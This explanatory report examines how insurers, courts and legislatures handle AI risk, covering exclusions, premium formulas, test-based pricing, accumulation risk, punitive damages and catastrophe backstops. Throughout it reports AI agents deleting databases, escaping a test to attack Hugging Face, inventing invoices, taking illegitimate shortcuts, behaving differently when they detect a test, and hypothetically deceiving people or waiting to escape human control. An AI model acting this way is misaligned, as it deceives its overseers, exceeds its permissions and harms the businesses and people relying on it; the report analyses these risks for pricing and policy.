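Many cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine describes new endorsements (amendments to a policy) which confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. Some also confirm cover for payments that employees make when deceived by a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The insurer QBE told Reuters that it treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risk. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters recognise that they need to keep offering a product that covers such events.

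These endorsements still require a security failure, so they don't cover the firm whose agent used valid credentials to delete its database. They also often have a sub-limit, a lower cap on one kind of loss. In Infosecurity Magazine's example, a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim.

A policy with a sub-limit for AI losses can pay less than a silent policy, which doesn't mention AI. The victim of the break-in would have received $1.55 million under a silent policy that treated the attack as one event. An endorsement that covered AI attacks but capped payment at $500,000 would have reduced that by more than $1 million. Policyholders offered such an endorsement should ask whether the cap applies to losses that the policy already covered.

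Cyber insurers differ on this approach. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now, and Stewarts finds that exclusions for attacks like the one on Hugging Face are not yet widespread. But National Law Review reports that insurers are already adding cyber exclusions for risks such as algorithmic bias and manipulated models, and Claims Journal reports that some are discussing exclusions for cases where a single model fails at many companies at once.

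### Policies written for AI

Businesses can also buy affirmative cover, which expressly insures AI risks, as an addition to an existing policy or as a standalone one. CFC, a specialist insurer, has added express AI wording to its technology E&O, professional liability and cyber policies, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). PYMNTS lists Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker as sellers of standalone policies, with limits from $2 million to $50 million.

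Most of these products cover named failures, such as false outputs, poor performance, leaked data or infringement of intellectual property. They suit a chatbot that invents a refund policy better than an agent that breaks into a server. One exception is a policy that ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voice agents, bought for liabilities its agents might cause. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* reports that the policy covers unauthorised actions. It relies on a safety standard from Trout's company.

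A $50 million limit would easily cover the deletion, the break-in or the flooded laboratory, but less than half of what Wolf River Electric is seeking from Google. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times as high, and they describe today's products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model when another company supplies it, to limit the risk that one faulty model causes losses at many customers. This exclusion would hurt many buyers, because hidden behaviour usually originates in the underlying model. A deployer with such a policy would be covered for its own configuration mistakes but perhaps not for the misaligned behaviour it feared. Trout and colleagues concede that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a model failure from a configuration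 error, so insurers and buyers could end up disputing the cause when a claim is made.

### Courts have not tested the exclusions

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on any of the new AI exclusions, and no insurer is publicly known to have denied a claim under one. ISO's exclusions date only from January 2026, and insurers and customers often settle disputes privately. Claims do seem to be coming, though. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

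Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects the first lawsuits to be over E&O and D&O policies. She told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet showed how courts would read the clauses (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

The closest ruling concerns social media and an ordinary general liability policy. In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram*, the Delaware Superior Court held that insurers did not have to defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children. Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* explains that the court found no accidental "occurrence" in the allegations because they concerned Meta's deliberate design of its platforms. The court applied California law, and its decision is open to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Insurance Coverage For Emerging AI And Social Media Liabilities*.

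An insurer could use the same reasoning against an AI developer that deliberately released a chatbot designed to keep users talking. E&O insurance might not help that developer, because these policies often exclude bodily injury and define it to include emotional distress. The reasoning applies less well to hidden behaviour. OpenAI chose to switch off its models' safeguards for a test, but it did not design the models to leave the test and attack Hugging Face, so it would have a better argument than Meta that the attack was an accident. A developer that runs a test after learning that its agents can escape would have a weaker argument.

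## How insurers price an agent that may behave differently when tested

An insurer that expressly covers AI agents has to set a price before it knows how often they will fail. Insurers normally estimate the failure rate from past claims, but agents have produced very few. Some insurers are therefore starting to use test results, which are a sound substitute only if an agent behaves in a customer's business as it did in the test.

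### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues propose this formula for the premium:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident each time the agent does a task, and exposure is the number of tasks. The expected loss is the product of these three. The next three terms adjust it up or down.

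Suppose a firm's agent handles 200,000 payments a year, one payment in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $50,000. The insurer expects two claims a year, totaling $100,000. It takes off 20% for good safeguards, raises the result by 50% because the firm works in finance, and raises it again by 25% for the risk that one fault hits many customers at once. That makes $150,000, and a margin of 25% of the premium brings the premium to $200,000. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's running costs, so the margin has to cover those too.

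Insurers can estimate severity partly from incidents that did not involve AI, since a data breach costs much the same whether a clerk or an agent caused it. For the worst cases, Trout and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as badly as possible. Insurers usually measure exposure by revenue or headcount, but counting the agent's activity directly would stop light users from subsidising heavy ones.

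System features include how much an agent can do without approval and how strong its safeguards are. Some defences against planted instructions block an attack by design, while others rely on recognising it and may miss a clever one. The sector matters because a mistake in finance can bring in regulators and cause market losses, while the same mistake in inventory management rarely does.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, an error in any one of them makes the premium wrong by the same factor. If the insurer underestimates the probability by a factor of five, the premium is a fifth of what it should be, even if the other estimates are accurate.

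### Why past claims are a poor guide

Probability is the hardest of these terms to estimate. Companies settle many claims privately, lawsuits can end years after the incident, and public databases rarely record what an incident cost. Agents also tend to fail by producing plausible but wrong results that nobody notices.

Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the product has changed. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold during a one-year policy.

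A table of past claims would quickly go out of date. Between 2023 and 2025, an index of reported incidents roughly doubled each year, while an index of AI usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% in two years, and an insurer that still used the 2023 rate in 2025 would have overestimated the frequency of incidents by a factor of five. It would probably have underestimated their severity, because the worst incidents were becoming more expensive. These figures come from Trout and colleagues, who warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of harm.

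Cyber insurers know which security measures reduce hacking claims, but that knowledge is little help in assessing agents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) describes Erin Kenneally's review of 357 publicly reported AI incidents. Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, found that in 329 of them no standard security measure, such as patching software or checking users' identities, would have prevented or substantially reduced the harm.

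Insurers have estimated risks without claims data before. Nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. Trout and colleagues attribute the insurers' accuracy partly to their own engineers and site inspections. Tests of an AI agent could play the same role, but an agent, unlike a reactor core, may behave differently when it is being tested.

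### What a clean test record is worth

Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability of failure with performance evaluations, which are realistic trials of the customer's own system doing its ordinary work. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their instructions and safeguards, and an industry average would hide the difference. The trials also measure the current version of the agent instead of last year's.

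If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% (three divided by 3,000) with 95% confidence. In the payments example, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 200 claims a year and $10 million in losses, 100 times what the insurer expected. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

Test results are even weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose it always behaves well when it suspects one, which happens in 90% of trials but never in real use. Only about 300 of the 3,000 trials then provide evidence about its conduct in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it suspects a test in every trial, 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with any failure rate in use.

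An insurer can't correct for this with a standard surcharge, because some models behave better in tests than in real use and others behave worse. When peralice left out the line that told Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark, the model took the illegitimate shortcut about five times as often. If the same ratio applied to the payments agent, and the insurer had measured its failure rate in tests the agent recognised as tests, the $200,000 premium should have been $1 million. But OpenAI found that some of its models behaved worse in tests than in real use, and a surcharge would make customers using those models pay too much. Trout and colleagues list scheming among the ways agents can fail, but their pricing method doesn't account for a model that behaves differently when tested.

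An insurer that suspects an agent behaves differently when tested should give more weight to the agent's permissions and limits than to its test results. Removing an agent's ability to delete records prevents deletions whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and a $10,000 limit on each payment caps the loss from each mistaken payment. The insurer still has to check that these restrictions work, since agents have already broken out of environments that their developers thought were closed.

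Insurers can also look at what an agent does after deployment. Trout and colleagues expect them to partner with model developers and cloud companies. These partners could report which tools an agent uses, how often it takes high-impact actions and whether human approvals happen as planned. Real use also produces far more data than testing. A year of 200,000 payments without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in 67,000, with the same 95% confidence. But the insurer has to carry the risk while it collects this evidence.

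### Pricing each task from the agent's record

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, take this idea further and price each task from a log of the agent's actions. Their method has three steps:

- Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
- It scores the action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it happens in the task, and how clearly the log could link it to a loss. The score for irreversibility multiplies all the others, so merely reading a file scores zero.
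- It combines the average score with the worst scores, converts the result into a probability of failure, and uses the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the insured loss.

Fixed rules do all of this, without an AI judge, so a customer or a claims handler can check the result.

In one worked example, an agent repairs code that reads dates and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check and score zero. The estimated chance of failure starts at 4.7%, rises to 5.9% when the agent edits the code and to 22.6% when it changes the database, and ends at 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is that amount plus 5%, plus 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, plus $50 for administration, for a total of $12,324.

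Few customers would pay $12,324 to insure $29,200 for a single task, especially as Xu and colleagues assume that an engineer's review costs about $80. The calculation is more useful as a reason to stop the agent and check its work before it changes the database. Their method includes a rule for when to do this, and the database change would trigger it.

On 25,000 simulated tasks, the average pricing error fell from $17,700, when every customer paid the same price for the same product, to $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. In a real market, overcharged customers would tend to leave, pushing up the price for everyone else.

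In practice, an insurer should expect an error much larger than $569. The simulation gave each task a true probability of failure and generated the action scores as noisy copies of it, so the scores were bound to track the risk. Scores from real logs are much less informative. On 5,000 records of coding agents, the score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

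Xu and colleagues also applied the method to 1,000 real coding records. Intervening whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100, and required checks on 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule, which intervened whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool, left that loss at about $5,000 and required checks on 25.7%. More accurate premiums alone did not reduce this loss, because a premium only transfers a loss to the insurer.

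The actions in these records were real, but Xu and colleagues had no claims to draw on, so they assigned dollar losses by rule, using 31 public incidents as a rough guide to scale. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, does not confirm the amounts. The rules also determine how much each intervention saves, so the 72% figure depends heavily on the rules' assumptions. It is better evidence that selective checks beat a blanket rule than of how much money they would save.

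The method is well suited to hidden behaviour because good conduct in a test earns no discount. But it scores actions by type and ignores whether they are honest. By default, a permanent deletion gets the maximum irreversibility score of 1.0, while adding a removable database record gets 0.2. The method would therefore probably flag the bookkeeping agent for deleting invoices, but it might well miss the invoices the agent invented. It also needs a log that the agent can't alter, so Hua and colleagues have separate software record each action.

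Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, because an agent that can do anything has no comparable history. They also say a major model upgrade should trigger a new assessment. An insurer could lose much of its evidence each time a developer replaces the model.

### Why selling more policies does not remove the risk

Insurance normally works because losses average out. If 10,000 houses each have an independent 1% chance of burning down, the number of fires will usually be close to 100. Agents that share a model can all fail in the same year for the same reason, and Xu and colleagues show mathematically why their losses then don't average out.

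Let *q* be the chance of a bad year, in which a shared fault affects every policyholder. The variance of the average claim, which measures how far it tends to stray from its mean, then has two parts. The first comes from each customer's individual luck and shrinks as the insurer sells more policies. The second comes from whether the year is normal or bad, and it doesn't shrink, because a bad year affects every policy. As the number of policies grows, the variance approaches

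*q*(1 − *q*) × (average loss in a bad year − average loss in a normal year)²

Suppose *q*, the chance of a bad year, is 1%, and the average loss per policy is $1,000 in a normal year and $100,000 in a bad one. The mean loss is then $1,990. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $99,000, or about $9,850, which is about five times the mean.

The table compares this with a case in which each customer has a separate 1% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses $1,000.

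| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average claim, separate causes | Standard deviation of the average claim, shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,850 | $9,850 |
| 100 | $985 | $9,850 |
| 10,000 | $99 | $9,850 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $9,850 |

This makes cover expensive. An insurer that sold 10,000 of these policies at $1,990 each would collect $19.9 million and owe $1 billion in a bad year. It would have to hold the difference as capital to be sure of paying. If its investors wanted a 10% annual return on that capital, the premium would have to be $10,900. That is about 5.5 times the expected claims, compared with an accumulation loading of 1.25 in the payments example.

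Spreading customers across different models helps a little. With three models that fail independently, each serving a third of the customers, the standard deviation falls to about $5,700. Insurers can reduce it further by adding more independent models, but not by selling more policies. Trout and colleagues put the three largest model developers' share of the market at over 80%, but note that each developer offers several families of models and that many applications keep a rival's model as a backup. Some causes would still affect every developer at once, such as an attack that works on all models or a court ruling that expands liability.

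Hidden behaviour can have the same effect without a catastrophe. Suppose the insurer of the payments agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its estimate is right and a 10% chance that the model fails ten times as often in use. Expected claims are then either $100,000 or $1 million per customer, with a mean of $190,000. By the same formula, the standard deviation of the average claim can't fall below $270,000, because an estimate that is wrong for one customer is probably wrong for every customer with that model.

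Xu and colleagues also simulated an insurer that had no outside capital or reinsurance. When the premium included 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, it covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulations. Including all of that loss raised the figure to 79.8%, but reduced the share of tasks worth buying cover for from 78.7% to 51.5%. Trout and colleagues think insurers can manage accumulation risk for now with exclusions and low limits, but expect the risk to grow quickly.

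### Certification standards

A small insurer cannot run thousands of trials for every applicant, so it may rely on a certificate from an outside auditor. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks:

| Standard | Owner | First released | Revised | Minimum test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | 2025 | Every quarter | Yes |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | 2025 | Unknown | No |
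| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | 2023 | Probably every five years | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2023 | Every few years | No |

The four frameworks differ most in how specific they are. For agents that invent facts, AIUC-1 prescribes particular technical safeguards and requires the agent to pass third-party tests. ISO 42001 does not mention the problem and only requires organisations to define and document their own checks. The AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards, but it is voluntary and offers no certificate. STAR for AI concentrates on cybersecurity.

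AIUC-1 looks the most useful of the four for pricing because it produces new test scores every quarter. But Trout and two co-authors work for the company that owns it. They disclose this, and say that they judged all four by the same criteria, used only the published texts and included AIUC-1's disadvantages, such as the heavier burden on the companies it certifies.

Quarterly tests account for changes in the model, but not for the chance that it recognises a test and behaves differently. An insurer could reasonably also ask for a comparison of the agent's conduct in tests with its logs from real use, and for some tests to be repeated with and without telling the agent that it is being tested. A large difference in either comparison would be a reason not to rely on the scores.

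AIUC-1 also has no controls for suppliers of the underlying model, so a thousand customers of one supplier could each hold a valid certificate and still suffer the same failure in the same week.

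## Losses larger than a company can pay

If a fault in a widely used model hit thousands of businesses in the same week, their losses could exceed the developer's insurance and everything it owns. A company that can't pay what a court might award is judgment-proof. Its victims go without compensation, and the company has less reason to prevent the loss.

### Why a bankrupt company stops counting

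A company worth V that causes a loss of L can pay at most V. If the chance of the loss is p, the company's expected cost is

p × (the smaller of V and L)

while the expected cost to everyone is p × L. As Weil points out, once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it larger costs the company nothing more.

Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The table adds the cost of each programme to the expected loss under strict liability.

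| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the $200 million programme, but the developer does best with the $10 million one.

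Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives because a careful developer can escape liability. This works for the middle programme if courts accept it as reasonable care, since the developer would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which beats $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to choose the most expensive programme, but the figures don't support that. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so no rule that only makes it pay damages would justify spending $200 million.

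Limited liability protects the owners too. A shareholder who invested $10,000 can lose that money, but victims can't claim her house. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, argues that limited liability assumes victims can be compensated some other way, such as through insurance, and that no such arrangement can cover the losses from a catastrophe.

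The largest developers are worth far more than $5 billion. Common Dreams cites a reported valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic, almost ten times the cost of a $200 billion disaster. But most of that value presumably reflects the future profits investors expect, and they would expect much less after a catastrophe. Anthropic has also reportedly committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the coming decade, and about 80% of that commitment is non-cancellable. In a bankruptcy, victims would probably have to share the remaining assets with the computing suppliers.

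*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a practical threshold based on whether a developer could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. A company worth $2 trillion probably could pay that much, but a smaller rival might not be able to. Insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

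### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes making the developer pay for a catastrophic risk while it still can. If a model causes a smaller accident through a risk that could also lead to an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected cost of $10 million, and a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident through the same flaw. Dividing $10 million by 1% gives punitive damages of $1 billion for the smaller accident. Before release, the developer therefore faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, or $10 million on average, which equals the catastrophe's expected cost.

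Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a fuller formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it cuts that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

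The formula is meant to stop developers from preventing small accidents while neglecting catastrophic risk. If the developer in the example halves the chance of an accident but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the punitive damages double to $2 billion and its expected bill stays at $10 million. It can lower that bill only by reducing the catastrophic risk or eliminating small accidents entirely.

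Weil does not always divide the expected cost of a catastrophe by the chance of the accident that leads to punitive damages. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, which does each of them $100,000 of harm. If releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages. But if the drug trial incident had only a 5% chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay just $100 million for a $2 billion risk. Full deterrence would require dividing the $2 billion by 5%, which gives $40 billion, or $400 million for each participant.

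### Three objections to the punitive damages

Nobody knows the probabilities, so the size of the award would depend on which expert the jury believed. The $1 billion award would be $10 billion if that expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000, and $100 million at one in ten million. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. But Weil also says the estimate must reflect what a reasonable person would have known at the time of training or release. Experts can therefore use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise their estimate of how likely those dangers were.

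Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate the chance that a system could cause a particular catastrophe, and the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harm from each route to catastrophe would give a lower bound on N. That figure is unreliable if the model detects that it is being evaluated and behaves differently.

American law is a more immediate obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the smaller accident in the example did $10 million of harm, a ratio of nine to one would allow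 only $90 million of the $1 billion.

Courts have sometimes allowed larger punitive awards. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, while the developer of a misaligned model may have tried to prevent the accident. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil notes, but they could not remove the constitutional limit.

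Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the awards would vary so much that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety work.

The warning accident may also never happen. Weil accepts that the scheme works only if such accidents are much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they probably can't cover harms that large. The $10 trillion example assumes 10,000 warning accidents per catastrophe. If there were only ten, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which almost no company could pay.

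Hidden behaviour strengthens this objection. Weil describes a system that understands its situation and serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system might cause no small accidents, so its developer would never pay punitive damages.

### Cover that a developer must buy

Under compulsory insurance, the developer pays a premium from the start, so the scheme doesn't depend on a warning. Weil proposes that legislatures require cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release the model if it could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself.

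This would change the $5 billion developer's calculation. If the developer must buy cover on top of its own assets, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, the $50 million safety programme becomes the better choice once the cover exceeds $3 billion. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% then saves more than the extra $40 million the programme costs. The $200 million programme becomes the best choice only when the cover exceeds $32.5 billion.

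Insurers do not sell cover on that scale. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the biggest developers want to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A requirement of $32.5 billion would therefore ban any developer that could not insure itself, and might leave the market to the few richest companies. The insurer must also be able to verify that a safety programme has reduced the risk, which is difficult if the model detects that it is being tested.

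### A mutual and catastrophe bonds

Developers could provide some of the missing cover themselves by forming a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Trout and colleagues think a mutual could also pay for shared safety research and put pressure on careless members, since each member would help pay for the others' disasters.

Trout and colleagues model their AI mutual insurer on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which American power companies founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NEIL pays for damage to its members' plants and some of the cost of long shutdowns, and Trout and colleagues consider it important to the industry's self-regulation. But it mainly covers its members' own losses, while separate insurers cover injuries to the public. An AI mutual would have to pay for outsiders' losses, which have no natural limit such as the cost of rebuilding a plant.

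An AI mutual would also have very few members. If five developers had to raise $20 billion in equal shares, each would owe $4 billion, and a flaw common to all their models could bankrupt several of them at once. Because the members would be direct competitors, they might resist giving one another's inspectors the access that peer pressure requires.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from other investors, who put the full sum into a trust and receive above-market interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money for victims would already be set aside, but tying up the whole sum is expensive. A $1 billion bond that paid eight percentage points above the safe rate would cost its issuer an extra $80 million a year. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

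Some scholars hope that the price of these bonds would show how investors judge the risk. Trout and colleagues doubt that it would show much, because developers know far more about their models than bond buyers do. It would also be hard to define what triggers a payout. A hurricane bond can use wind speed, but nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI catastrophe, and investors would dispute whether misaligned behaviour, a human attacker or an ordinary software fault had caused the loss.

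A proposal in Lawfare calls for shared residual liability, under which other frontier developers would pay whatever a bankrupt one could not. Trout and colleagues think this would encourage the industry to police itself. The scheme has the same weakness as a mutual, and a careful developer might pay heavily for a rival's mistake it could not have prevented.

### The nuclear bargain

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because power companies would not build nuclear plants without a limit on what an accident could cost them. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover for a nuclear accident, using figures from a 2021 government report. Ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. If a $100 billion AI disaster fell under the same limits, the government would pay about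 $86.5 billion.

Trout and colleagues credit the Act with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market and helping the industry grow. Weil thinks the Act and the strict safety rules that came with it together almost entirely stifled nuclear power. These judgements are hard to test because the liability limit and the safety rules affected the same plants.

The Act did little to reward safety. Trout explains that the government calculated its indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running its plant more carefully.

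*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) nevertheless proposes adapting the nuclear rules to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes up to a fixed limit, and victims could not sue anyone else. Because every claim would go to one company, insurers wouldn't have to hold money against the same disaster under several policies. Trout argues that the limit would do little harm to incentives, because a company already can't pay more than it has.

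That is true of the developer with $5 billion, but not of one that could pay $200 billion. If the chance of such a disaster is 1%, a limit of $13.5 billion would cut the richer developer's expected bill from $2 billion to $135 million.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for a different reason. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can write rules to make up for the model's weaker incentive for safety, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Weil therefore wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurers.

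To fix the pricing, Trout also proposes that the government indemnify developers and that anyone training a model above a certain size pay a fee based on the risk of each training run. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss would mean a fee of $10 million. The average cost is the same as under Weil's punitive damages, but the developer pays the fee whether or not a warning accident happens.

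The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and pay them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and an answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 10% of experts would estimate the risk at one in 10,000, and 30% do, that answer scores well. An expert who believes that most others are honest does best by being honest too. Because a developer has a reason to understate its own risk, the government could ignore that developer's answer when setting the developer's fee.

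Honest experts can still be wrong, especially about behaviour that no test has revealed. The method would collect what they know about such behaviour, which may be very little. Trout also accepts that the method needs more testing, and that neither a government nor a company could pay for human extinction.

### Terrorism insurance after 2001

A government that makes no plans may have to step in anyway. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurance policies covered terrorism without charging properly for it, and afterwards insurers rushed to exclude it. Trout and colleagues describe how airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so flights were grounded and major construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

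Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002. It requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the losses from a very large attack. The programme brought insurers back into the market, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

A similar subsidy for AI would probably damage incentives more, because a developer decides what to train, how long to test it and when to release it, while the owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack. The case for a public backstop is therefore stronger if the developer pays a fee that rises with the risk, or has to meet safety conditions in return.

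Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. The estimate assumes that insurers suddenly withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators clamp down and investors pull out. It draws on the September 11 attacks and on an analogy with two studies, from 2014 and 2015, of hypothetical cyber disasters, one of which was an attack on the US power grid.

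Their own figures for the 2001 attacks suggest a much smaller effect. In 2026 dollars, the attacks cost about $14 billion in lives and $42 billion in property, and about $150 billion once lost output is included, which is less than three times the direct damage. If "several trillion" means $3 trillion, the AI estimate assumes a total about 30 times the direct damage. Losses from an AI disaster could spread further because so much investment now depends on the technology, but the estimate is best read as a bad scenario whose likelihood nobody has calculated.

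### What legislatures have taken up

As of early December 2026, no legislature is known to have adopted any of these schemes for AI. Legislatures have concentrated on preventing disasters. Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026) reports that in July Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring outside audits of developers' safety plans, starting in 2028. Such audits may make a catastrophe less likely, but they don't provide money to compensate victims.

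The main bills in Congress take a similar approach. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain a way to shut down their systems. Neither bill had reached a committee vote by August. Both, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse if they don't pass before January.

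Some industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop, according to Hindustan Times. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in both government and the industry oppose a related idea, shielding developers from liability, on the grounds that the threat of having to pay makes developers manage their risks.

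## What companies must tell investors

If a developer cannot pay for the harm its model does, its shareholders lose money along with the victims. American securities law lets those shareholders sue only if the company misled them, so a company may sell shares in a dangerous business as long as it properly discloses the danger.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) is the first by a major developer of frontier models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cleared the offering on 18 November 2026. CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) reports that the company offered about 956 million of the 980 million shares and existing shareholders offered the rest.

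### Errors in the registration statement

Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus for investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that was required by the rules or needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

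Buyers don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the issuing company's liability virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the filing was accurate, but the company can't use this defence.

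If Anthropic's shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $53, and buyers of all 980 million shares still held them when they sued, damages would start at $29.4 billion. The company may subtract any part of the fall that it proves had another cause. If it proved that a general slump in technology shares caused $20 of the $30 fall, it would owe $9.8 billion.

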